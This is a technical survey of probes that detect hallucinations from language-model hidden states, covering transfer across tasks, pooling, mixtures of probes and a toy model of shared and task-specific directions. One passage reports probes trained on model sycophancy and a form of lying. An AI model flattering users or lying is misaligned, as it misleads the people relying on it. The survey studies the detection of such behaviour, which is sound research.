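# Mixtures of probes and multi-task training for detecting hallucinations from hidden states

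## Hidden states, probes and what a general detector must do

A large language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers call such wrong answers hallucinations. Many detection methods use only the model's outputs, for instance by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them. Others use the model's hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers it computes while generating text. A small classifier called a probe takes one of these vectors as input and estimates whether the answer is wrong. Probes need little extra computation, because the language model computes its hidden states anyway and its own parameters stay fixed. But a probe trained on one kind of problem often fails on another, so researchers have trained a single probe on many kinds of problem together, or combined several probes, hoping to get a detector that works on every kind.

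The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a survey that found 31 frameworks for it, and they count every kind of error as a hallucination. Most work on probes uses the word similarly, to mean an incorrect answer. In summarization, and in questions about a supplied document, it means a claim that the source text does not support, even if the claim is true.

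A probe requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of it comes from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It is not known whether the findings hold for the largest commercial models.

### From a question to a labelled hidden state

Orgad and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The model receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time: "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." Each token enters the model as a vector, which each layer revises in turn. The hidden state h(t, ℓ) is the vector for token t after layer ℓ. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model that appears often in this literature, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, so a 20-token reply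 produces 560 hidden states.

Most probes use only one of them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden state at the end of the answer, either at the stop token or at the one before it. A token's hidden state depends on all the text that precedes it, so the last one can carry information about the whole reply. Orgad and colleagues got better results by probing the token that determines whether the answer is correct, which is "Hartford" in the example. For Mistral-7b-instruct on the trivia questions of the TriviaQA dataset, moving the probe there from the last generated token raised its score from 0.71 to 0.85, on a scale (AUROC, explained below) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, this method needs a separate program to find the answer inside the reply first.

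A probe's designer must also choose which layer to read, and the best layer varies by task. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes on three sizes of Qwen3 and found that the best layer was typically about 70% of the way through the network for trivia and school mathematics, but about 90% for medical exam questions. A designer who has no labelled examples from a task has no way to choose the best layer for it.

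Training also requires answers already marked right or wrong. The dataset supplies a reference answer, called the "gold" answer, which here is "Hartford". The simplest rule marks a reply as right if it contains the gold answer before any wrong alternative. Orgad and colleagues use such a rule on most of their datasets. On one dataset it rejected correct replies, so they gave a second language model the question, the gold answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply was right. Azizian and colleagues use a judging model throughout.

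Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared several labelling methods with human annotators on 450 answers. Judging models agreed best with the humans, while most of the common scores based on word overlap or text similarity agreed poorly. Random labelling errors move every detector's measured score towards chance without favouring any detector. But if the errors depend on something that a detector also picks up, such as the length of the reply, the detector scores higher by predicting the labelling method's mistakes. In the paper's benchmark, answer length alone was competitive with dedicated detection methods under word-overlap labels but came last under judging models.

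### Two linear probes

The most common probe is logistic regression. It computes

p(right) = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, θ is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and θ·h is the sum of the products of their entries. Training looks for the θ and b that minimize

(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

over N labelled answers, with yᵢ = +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The sum penalizes mistakes, and confident mistakes most. The last term keeps the weights small, to a degree that λ controls. The points where θ·h + b = 0 form the boundary between "right" and "wrong": a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in 3,584.

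Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed a simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe, which needs no optimization at all. Its weight vector is the difference between two averages:

θ = μ(right) − μ(wrong),

where μ(right) is the average hidden state of the right answers and μ(wrong) that of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the natural boundary lies halfway between the averages.

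An invented example with hidden states of two numbers shows how the two probes differ. In task A, the right answers have hidden states (6, 4) and (2, 0), and the wrong ones have (4, 4) and (0, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0) and the boundary is at a first coordinate of 3. Logistic regression with very light regularization settles close to the direction (1, −1), and b = −1 puts its boundary midway between the right and wrong answers. We then apply both probes, unchanged, to a task B, where a positive score means "right".

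| Task | True label | Hidden state (x, y) | Mass-mean score, 2x − 6 | Logistic score, x − y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | (6, 4) | 6 | 1 |
| A | right | (2, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| A | wrong | (4, 4) | 2 | −1 |
| A | wrong | (0, 0) | −6 | −1 |
| B | right | (4, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| B | right | (4, 4) | 2 | −1 |
| B | wrong | (2, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| B | wrong | (2, 4) | −2 | −3 |

On task A, logistic regression classifies all four answers correctly, giving each right answer a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the mass-mean probe classifies two correctly. On task B, the mass-mean probe gets all four and logistic regression gets two. Correctness shifts the first coordinate by 2 in both tasks. In task A, some other property of the answers, perhaps their length, moves both coordinates together, and logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel that movement. In task B, the same property moves only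 the second coordinate, so the tilt causes errors.

Marks and Tegmark make this point more generally. They correct the mass-mean probe for such interference only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data. Real tasks may not differ so conveniently, and in their own transfer tests the uncorrected probe did only about as well as logistic regression on the larger models.

### Ranking and deciding

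A detector can rank answers well and still make poor decisions. Suppose a probe assigns each of six answers a suspicion score, 1 − p(right). Three wrong answers score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20, and three right ones score 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher suspicion score than a random right one, so an AUROC below 0.5 would mean that the probe ranks answers backwards. Here the wrong answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.20 against 0.30), which gives an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold for flagging an answer. At 0.5 the detector flags nothing and is correct on three of the six answers, no better than chance. At 0.35 it flags two of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, so it is correct on five of six.

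*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect claims a source text does not support, with AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894. One probe ranked answers better than a rival detector but had a lower F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 (0.763 against 0.792). F1 is a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. On text from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40.

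### The hope of a single truth direction

The idea that one probe might work for everything goes back to two 2023 papers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a fact from elsewhere in the same table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran the sentences through two open-weight models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, then trained a small neural network on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA2. Half the sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50%. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly whether a sentence was true gave about 54%.

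They then tried the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. For the best of the five layers they examined, the AUROC was 0.76 but the accuracy was only 64%, because the classifier labeled too many sentences as true. When they used 30% of the new sentences to pick a better threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

Marks and Tegmark studied the geometry of hidden states using plain statements ("The city of [city] is in [country]") and the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated visibly when the hidden states were plotted in two dimensions, and probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. They also added the mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations to the hidden states of false vocabulary statements.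 This shifted the 13-billion-parameter model's true/false output 85% of the way to its output for true statements, compared with 33% for the direction from logistic regression. These interventions are stronger evidence than classification accuracy because they connect the direction to the model's output. A direction in hidden-state space that separates true from false statements came to be known as a truth direction.

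In the same paper, Marks and Tegmark found that in some layers, true and false statements separated along one direction and their negations along a nearly perpendicular one. They also note that Azaria and Mitchell's earlier classifier failed on sentences containing "not". They used only simple, uncontroversial statements and explicitly excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth. Processing somebody else's sentence about Hanoi differs from working through an arithmetic problem and getting it wrong. The experiments therefore did not establish the universal truth direction that they led people to hope for.

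### What "general" has to mean

Reports that a probe "detects hallucinations" can rest on three quite different claims.

**The probe works on the task that supplied its training examples.** A task is a kind of problem, such as trivia or arithmetic, and the test uses new questions from the same data. Many results support this claim. For example, Mrykhin and Malykh trained a separate ordinary linear probe for each task on Qwen3-8B, reaching an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia, 0.78 on school mathematics and 0.70 on medical questions. Such results show that something in the hidden states correlates with correctness on that task, but it could be the difficulty of the question or the form of the reply.

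**One probe fits many tasks at once.** Researchers train a pooled probe on the combined examples of several tasks and test it on new questions from the same tasks. A pooled probe is convenient because nobody has to sort incoming questions by task. But it can succeed even if the tasks have nothing in common. A single vector θ has thousands of weights, so it can hold one rule for trivia and another for arithmetic, provided that the hidden states of the two tasks differ enough for the rules not to interfere.

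A probe is a general detector only if it works on unseen tasks, since no list of training tasks will cover everything people ask a language model. A task is unseen if it contributed nothing to training, to the choice of settings such as the layer, or to the threshold. The usual check is to train on all tasks but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each task.

The definition is strict, and published results often meet only part of it. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) group similar datasets into tasks and test probes both on new datasets from tasks seen in training and on tasks left out of training entirely. A probe that is trained on one collection of trivia questions and works on another has passed only the first, easier test. Azaria and Mitchell's 83% likewise comes from new topics within one task, judging short factual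 sentences, and is the score of whichever of five layers did best on those held-out topics. Their 71% on sentences generated by OPT used a threshold set with some of those same sentences.

In a further experiment with Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on two of their three datasets and tested it on the remaining one. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. However, the probe may have needed more variety than two training datasets provide.

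The first of the two remedies is pooling, which trains one probe on data from several tasks. If short replies tend to be correct in one task and wrong in another, length becomes a poor guide to correctness across the pooled data, so training should shift the weight to whatever signals the tasks share, if they share any. Among the early studies, Liu and colleagues pooled the most datasets, more than 40. The other remedy keeps several probes and combines their outputs. In a mixture of probes, a gate computes from the hidden state how much each probe should count for a given input, so trivia and arithmetic can each have their own probe. A layer ensemble trains probes on different layers of the same model and averages their outputs or takes a vote, without a gate. Unseen tasks are difficult for the gate because it has to weight probes that had no training examples from those tasks.

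## Probes trained on one task and tested on others

In the experiments that led researchers to pool tasks and combine probes, some probes did almost as well on a new task as on the one they were trained on, while others fell to near chance. Much depends on what the researchers counted as a new task, which ranged from a change in the prompt's wording to a switch from trivia questions to computer code.

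### Summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, an early and influential study, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 three tasks, each with a source text: summarizing a news article, continuing a conversation using a sentence of background knowledge, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. They counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not support it. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in every response, and the majority decided. They found hallucinations in 28% of the summaries, 70% of the dialogue replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions.

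Each probe took a weighted average of the hidden states across the response, with learned weights, and applied logistic regression to it. A layer of the model has two components (attention and feed-forward), and the team trained a separate probe on the output of each component in every layer. They then froze these probes and combined them:

p(hallucination) = σ(Σ βₖ pₖ),

where pₖ is the output of the k-th probe and βₖ is its learned weight. This is a layer ensemble, with learned weights that are the same for every input.

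When tested on the task it was trained on, the ensemble reached an F1 of 0.75 for summaries, 0.94 for dialogue and 0.90 for restaurants. A professional annotator with access to the training labels scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79. The best single layer scored only 0.01 or 0.02 below the ensemble. This difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gave no evidence that different layers carry different signs of hallucination.

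For the transfer test, the team retrained the ensemble on equal amounts of data from one task or two. The random baseline in the table flags responses with whatever probability gives the best F1.

| Tested on | Random baseline | Trained on one other task | Trained on both other tasks | Trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.43 | 0.67 (dialogue), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
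| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.84 (summaries), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.06 (summaries), 0.71 (dialogue) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The baseline matters because a detector that flags every response can get a high F1 when hallucinations are common. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags). If a fraction p of the responses contain a hallucination, a detector that flags everything has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For p = 0.54, that is 0.70, so the dialogue probe's F1 of 0.71 on restaurant descriptions is barely better than flagging every response.

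CH-Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the probes don't generalize holds for restaurants and mostly for dialogue, but not for summaries, where the transferred probes came within 0.05 of the probe trained on summaries and were far above the baseline. The F1 of 0.06 is also hard to interpret. Because about half the responses contained hallucinations, it most likely means that the probe flagged almost nothing, and a different threshold might have helped. AUROC would have shown whether the problem was poor ranking or a badly placed threshold, but the paper reports only F1 for these tests.

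The labels also meant slightly different things in each task. Annotators marked an entire dialogue reply as one hallucination if it only expressed an opinion ("yea it is pretty hard"), since it used nothing from the source. The other two tasks have no obvious counterpart. Transfer could fail even within a single task. A probe trained on the hallucinations in Llama's own summaries had an F1 of 0.17 on reference summaries that people had edited to add errors, compared with 0.86 for a probe trained on such edited summaries.

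Probes trained on two tasks did only about as well as the better of the two single-task probes. CH-Wang and colleagues offered two explanations. Each probe might have overfitted to peculiarities of its own task or dataset, in which case training on a mixture of many more tasks might isolate a consistent signal of hallucination. The other explanation is that no consistent signal exists. "Mixture" here means a mixture of training data, which would produce a single pooled probe; mixtures of several probes came later.

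### How much the output probabilities already explain

Orgad and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine, producing a transfer matrix. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five of the datasets contain factual questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, a set of questions about film roles, and HotpotQA both with and without its supporting text. Winobias and Winogrande test common-sense reasoning, and MNLI involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The last two are a set of mathematics problems and a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

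Two of their choices make transfer look better. For each test dataset, they used the token position and layer that worked best on that dataset, so the test task was not strictly unseen. They also scored each cell as max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so a probe that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, scores 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether the hidden states of two tasks share an axis, but a user would need labelled answers from the new task to find out that the probe's scores need reversing. With this scoring, no cell can fall below 0.5, and chance variation pushes the average above 0.5.

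Most cells were above 0.5, but probes trained on other datasets rarely beat a baseline that requires no training on labelled answers. The baseline is the lowest logit among the tokens of the answer itself. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.53 on Winobias and 0.71 on mathematics, while probes trained on the same dataset scored 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92.

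This result is the most damaging to the idea of a universal truth direction, because it suggests that earlier reports overstated transfer. The difference in AUROC shows that, for most pairs of datasets, a user who already had the logits would gain little by replacing them with a probe trained on another dataset. It does not show that the transferred probe and the logits carry the same information. Two detectors with equal scores can flag different answers, and combining them might then beat both.

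Probes transferred better among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film questions, which all require recalling facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which the paper groups as common-sense reasoning. The paper concludes that truthfulness is "skill-specific", meaning that a model encodes it in several separate ways, each tied to the skill a task requires. Transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics did not fit this pattern. It worked differently in the two directions, and the paper has no explanation for the difference.

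### Trivia, biology and arithmetic

Azizian and colleagues at Apple repeated the experiment with tighter controls. They used seven datasets: Natural Questions and SimpleQA for general knowledge, TriviaQA and SQuAD for questions that come with a passage of text, BioASQ for biology, SVAMP for simple arithmetic, and GSM8K for longer mathematical word problems. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each model, they trained probes at two layers (the last and the one at 75% of the depth) and two token positions (the stop token and the token before it), for twelve matrices in all.

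Within each matrix, every pair of datasets used the same layer and token position, and the team tuned the regularization by cross-validation on the training data alone, so the test task had no influence on the probe. They reported plain AUROC, averaged over five runs, and compared each transferred probe with one trained on the test task.

The probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. BioASQ and the two mathematics datasets were not part of this group, and most other combinations performed substantially worse. Results were similar across the other layers, token positions and models, so an unlucky choice of these settings probably doesn't explain the pattern. The grouping broadly agrees with what Orgad and colleagues found, although their account has more difficulty explaining the biology result. Answering biology questions also largely requires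 recalling facts, so if skill alone determined which probes transferred, BioASQ should have joined the trivia group.

Azizian and colleagues also reviewed eleven earlier studies of transfer and classed two as promising, four as mixed and five as generally negative. In one of the mixed studies, probes for reasoning problems transferred between similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed. Azizian and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark's paper as encouraging in their introduction but list it among the negative studies in their review. The two descriptions are largely compatible because Marks and Tegmark's results depend heavily on which of their datasets are used for training and which for testing.

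### When probes did transfer

The most favourable result concerns prompts. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, and asked them again under four kinds of prompt: instructions to be truthful, text in the voice of a persona, a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need a passing grade on a hard test, and ordinary realistic requests. The three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong, depending on the dataset and the prompt.

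Different prompts caused errors on different questions. For any two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% of the questions that the model got wrong under at least one were wrong under both. But when the team trained a linear probe on answers from one kind of prompt and tested it on another, its performance fell by less than 5%. The authors infer that the errors share an underlying mechanism. However, the model, dataset and answer format stayed the same in these tests, which included only errors on questions the model could demonstrably answer correctly. The experiment shows that a probe need not depend on the wording of a prompt, but it does not test whether a probe transfers between tasks.

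Other favourable results come from detectors that use individual neurons instead of hidden states. Each layer's feed-forward component contains thousands of neurons, whose combined output updates the hidden state. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote its answer. It then fed these contributions into a logistic regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons kept a nonzero weight.

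They trained this classifier only on TriviaQA, for six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 70% to 84% on new TriviaQA questions, 63% to 72% on Natural Questions and 66% to 76% on BioASQ. They also tested it on questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". Its accuracy there was 72% to 97% for five of the models but 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, below the 51% achieved with randomly chosen neurons. For Mistral-7B, randomly chosen neurons achieved 81%, so that part of the test may have been easy.

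In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of this kind on each of the three question-answering datasets and tested every combination of training and test dataset on Gemma 3 4B. The table gives AUROC, with balanced accuracy in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

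| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 (0.71) | 0.87 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.65) |
| BioASQ | 0.63 (0.50) | 0.97 (0.91) | 0.65 (0.50) |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.81 (0.54) | 0.70 (0.68) |

Every AUROC is above 0.5 without reversing any scores. The TriviaQA classifier scored 0.87 on BioASQ, 0.10 below the classifier trained on BioASQ itself. All three classifiers did well on BioASQ, which suggests that its wrong answers were easy to spot, so the 0.87 is less impressive than it looks. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The BioASQ classifier was the best of the three on BioASQ but the worst on each of the other two datasets. At its default threshold it did no better than guessing on those two, although it ranked their answers somewhat better than chance.

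The selection of questions probably helped too. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. This excludes questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, which a detector in actual use would have to handle.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Azizian and colleagues' finding that BioASQ differs from the other datasets. The studies used different models, chose and labelled answers differently, and gave the classifier different inputs (hidden states or neuron contributions). Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

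The neuron classifiers also failed when the tasks were less alike. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained them on six datasets covering trivia, court rulings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and security flaws in code. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the mean AUROC was 0.783 on the training domain and 0.563 on the others.

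The code dataset makes the failure look slightly worse than it is. Classifiers trained on it scored only 0.585 even when tested on the same dataset, and it is involved in ten of the thirty transfers from one domain to another. If those ten all scored 0.5, the remaining twenty would average about 0.59. That is still far below 0.82, the average for classifiers trained and tested on the same domain across the other five. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute the gap to the type of knowledge involved, but their datasets also differ in format. TriviaQA requires a free answer, while others require a choice among options or a simple label. A classifier that had learned to recognize doubtful free answers could fail on multiple-choice questions about the same facts.

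Similarity between tasks does not reliably predict whether a probe will transfer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on FinQA and TAT-QA, two benchmarks of financial question answering that look like the same task to a person, using three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Moving a probe from one benchmark to the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse on the new benchmark than measures computed from the model's output. So a user cannot tell from the description of a new task whether an existing probe will work on it.

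### What a failed transfer leaves open

A probe can score low in a transfer matrix because of the layer it was trained on, even if the tasks share a signal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well. Transfer matrices for layer 6 and for a middle layer would therefore support opposite conclusions, although the probes at both layers were nearly perfect on their own task. The scoring rule that treats 0.3 as 0.7 would count the reversed rankings as near-perfect transfer.

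The training data may also cause poor transfer. A probe trained on a single task may rely on a cue specific to that task, such as the length of the reply, and fail on other tasks even if their hidden states share a signal it could have used. A single-task matrix does not show whether this happened or whether there is no shared signal, so it is not enough to determine which of CH-Wang and colleagues' two explanations is correct.

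*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports how well probes transferred between tasks in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five "truth types" worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on all five. Probes trained on a form of lying that the paper calls "expectation-inverted" did even worse, with an AUROC of about 0.28. But a linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. So one direction worked for all the domains, though nobody could have inferred this from the failed transfers.

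But the training data in that last experiment included every domain tested, so none was an unseen task. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance still dropped substantially.

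## What pooling and routing can achieve in a simple model

A probe that fails on a new task may still have picked up part of a signal that all the tasks share. A small mathematical model shows how much of that signal a probe could recover from pooled training data, and what a gate could add. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are calculated from invented quantities, not measured in a language model.

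### A shared shift and a specific shift

Let δᵢ be the weight vector of the mass-mean probe for task i, or the task's "mean difference" for short. The model assumes that it has two parts:

δᵢ = a·u + b·vᵢ

All tasks share the direction u, and vᵢ is specific to task i. These directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The shift along u has size a, and the shift along vᵢ has size b. The hidden states of right and wrong answers are normally distributed around their respective averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction ("unit noise").

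Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020) analysed a closely related model in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* to explain why classifiers fail on new kinds of data, and they tested their remedy on images and speech. In their model, unlike this one, the tasks share the same few specific directions, a difference that matters later.

### From separation to AUROC

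A linear probe with weights w gives an answer the score w·h. Dividing w by its length |w| leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged and gives the scores a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The average scores of right and wrong answers then differ by

d = w·δ / |w|.

The score of a random right answer minus that of a random wrong one follows a normal distribution with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

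AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Hassan, Huttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Metric for Linear Classifiers*, give the general formula, which also covers noise that differs by direction.

A task-specific probe uses the task's own mean difference, w = δᵢ. Its separation is the length of that difference, √(a² + b²). According to *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), no detector can exceed the resulting AUROC when the two groups are normal with the same noise.

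A pooled probe adds up the mean differences of k tasks:

w = δ₁ + … + δₖ = k·a·u + b·(v₁ + … + vₖ)

The shared parts all point the same way, so together they have length k·a. The specific parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras their sum has length only √k·b. This gives

|w| = √(k²a² + k·b²).

An unseen task has the mean difference a·u + b·v, where v is at right angles to everything in the pool. Only the shared part contributes to the product: w·δ = k·a·a = k·a². Therefore

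d = k·a² / √(k²a² + k·b²) = a / √(1 + b²/(k·a²)).

As k grows, b²/(k·a²) shrinks towards zero and d approaches a, the separation along the shared direction alone. For a task in the pool, the product gains an extra b² because the sum contains that task's specific shift. The separation is then √(a² + b²/k), which falls towards a as the pool grows.

### The numbers for a = 1 and b = 1.7

With these values, a task-specific probe has d = √3.89 = 1.97 and an AUROC of about 0.92, which is good but not unusual for a probe tested on its own task. The last two columns of the table show the results when the tasks share nothing (a = 0) and b stays at 1.7.

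| Tasks in the pool | Unseen task, a = 1 | Task in the pool, a = 1 | Unseen task, a = 0 | Task in the pool, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A probe trained on one other task scores 0.64 on an unseen task. Pooling six tasks raises the score to 0.72, and pooling more can't raise it above 0.76. A probe trained on the task itself scores 0.92. More data from other tasks can't close this gap, because the shift specific to a new task can only be learned from labeled examples of that task.

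A probe's score on the tasks in its training pool is a poor guide to its score on new tasks. With six pooled tasks that have nothing in common, the probe still scores 0.69 on them but performs at chance on new ones.

Comparing probes with one another can also mislead. Two task-specific probes in the model have a cosine similarity of a²/(a² + b²) = 0.26, which puts them about 75 degrees apart even though a shared direction exists. Azizian and colleagues took nearly perpendicular probe directions as evidence against a universal one. In the model, a small cosine shows that the task-specific shifts are large compared with the shared one, and only a cosine of exactly zero would rule out a shared direction.

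### Adding a gate

A mixture of probes could keep all six task-specific probes (often called experts) and use a gate to select among them. If the gate routes every input from a known task to the matching expert, the score on known tasks returns to 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the pooled probe.

On an unseen task there is no matching expert. If the gate sends the whole task to one of the six, that expert is simply a borrowed probe and scores 0.64, which is worse than the 0.72 from pooling. A softer gate gives expert j a weight gⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the weighted scores. Its separation on an unseen task is

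d = a² / √(a² + b²·Σgⱼ²).

Equal weights minimize Σgⱼ², giving 1/k, and reproduce the pooled probe exactly. A gate that puts 0.75 on one of the six experts and 0.05 on each of the others scores 0.67. So in this model no gate can do better than pooling on a new task, and a gate can match pooling only by detecting that the input is unfamiliar and weighting the experts equally.

This result assumes that the unseen task has nothing in common with any particular expert. If its specific direction instead has a cosine of 0.5 with that of one known task, that task's expert scores 0.81 and the pooled probe 0.76. The expert outperforms the pooled probe whenever the cosine exceeds about 0.3. A gate can therefore help on a new task that closely resembles an old one, if it picks the right expert without labelled examples.

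### Predictions

If the model is roughly right, leave-one-task-out scores should rise quickly with the first few tasks and then level off. In the model, going from one task to six adds 0.08, going from six to forty adds another 0.03, and all further tasks together add less than 0.01. The second task adds only about 0.03, which CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment with two training tasks could easily have missed. A curve that stayed at 0.5 with dozens of varied training tasks would be much stronger evidence that the tasks share nothing.

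More tasks should also help more than more examples per task. The table assumes that the mean differences are known exactly, whereas a real probe estimates them from m labelled answers per task, half of them right. In D dimensions with unit noise, the estimation errors change the separation on an unseen task to approximately

d ≈ a² / √(a² + b²/k + 4D/(k·m)).

The last term depends only on the total number of labelled answers, k·m. The middle term depends only on the number of tasks, so labelling more answers per task does not reduce it. With D = 100, six tasks with 800 answers each give an AUROC of 0.71, and ten times as many answers from the same six tasks give 0.72. Spreading the original 4,800 answers over forty tasks gives 0.74.

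Liu and colleagues report the same pattern from their pool of more than 40 datasets. Adding more varied datasets improved accuracy considerably, while an average of only ten examples per dataset was enough to perform well. Under the formula, forty tasks with ten examples each would reach only about 0.55 if the noise were equally strong in all dimensions of a hidden state with D = 3,584, compared with 0.69 for D = 100. So either the noise that matters occupies far fewer dimensions, or their method of selecting a small part of the model's internal state removed much of it.

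In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) give a more general theory that also counts tasks separately from examples. They ask how many tasks a learner must see to do acceptably on nearly every other task from the same source, assuming only that some classifier has a tolerable error rate, say 30%, on all of them. In the model with a = 1, a probe along u comes close to that rate, with an error of Φ(−0.5), or 31%, on every task, but with a = 0 it does no better than chance.

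Dwork and colleagues prove that a finite number of tasks suffices for any family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the family is. The number of tasks their guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. Linear probes on 3,584 numbers have a VC dimension of 3,585, so the guarantee could require thousands of tasks. The simple model needs only a few dozen because it makes strong assumptions about how tasks are related. Both results also assume that the new task is drawn from the same source as the training tasks, but a list of public benchmarks is not a random sample of what people ask a language model.

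The model predicts that gates help mainly on familiar inputs. A mixture should clearly outperform pooling on new questions from its training tasks, but most of that advantage should disappear, or even reverse, on a task left out of training.

### Where real hidden states differ

The formula for AUROC is accurate in at least one setting. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets of right and wrong answers that the models read but did not write. Along the mean difference, the separation d was between 1.2 and 1.6. The formula predicts AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87 from these values, which matches the measured range. Removing the mean-difference direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. These results support the assumption that right and wrong answers differ mainly by a shift, but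 the other assumptions are less well supported.

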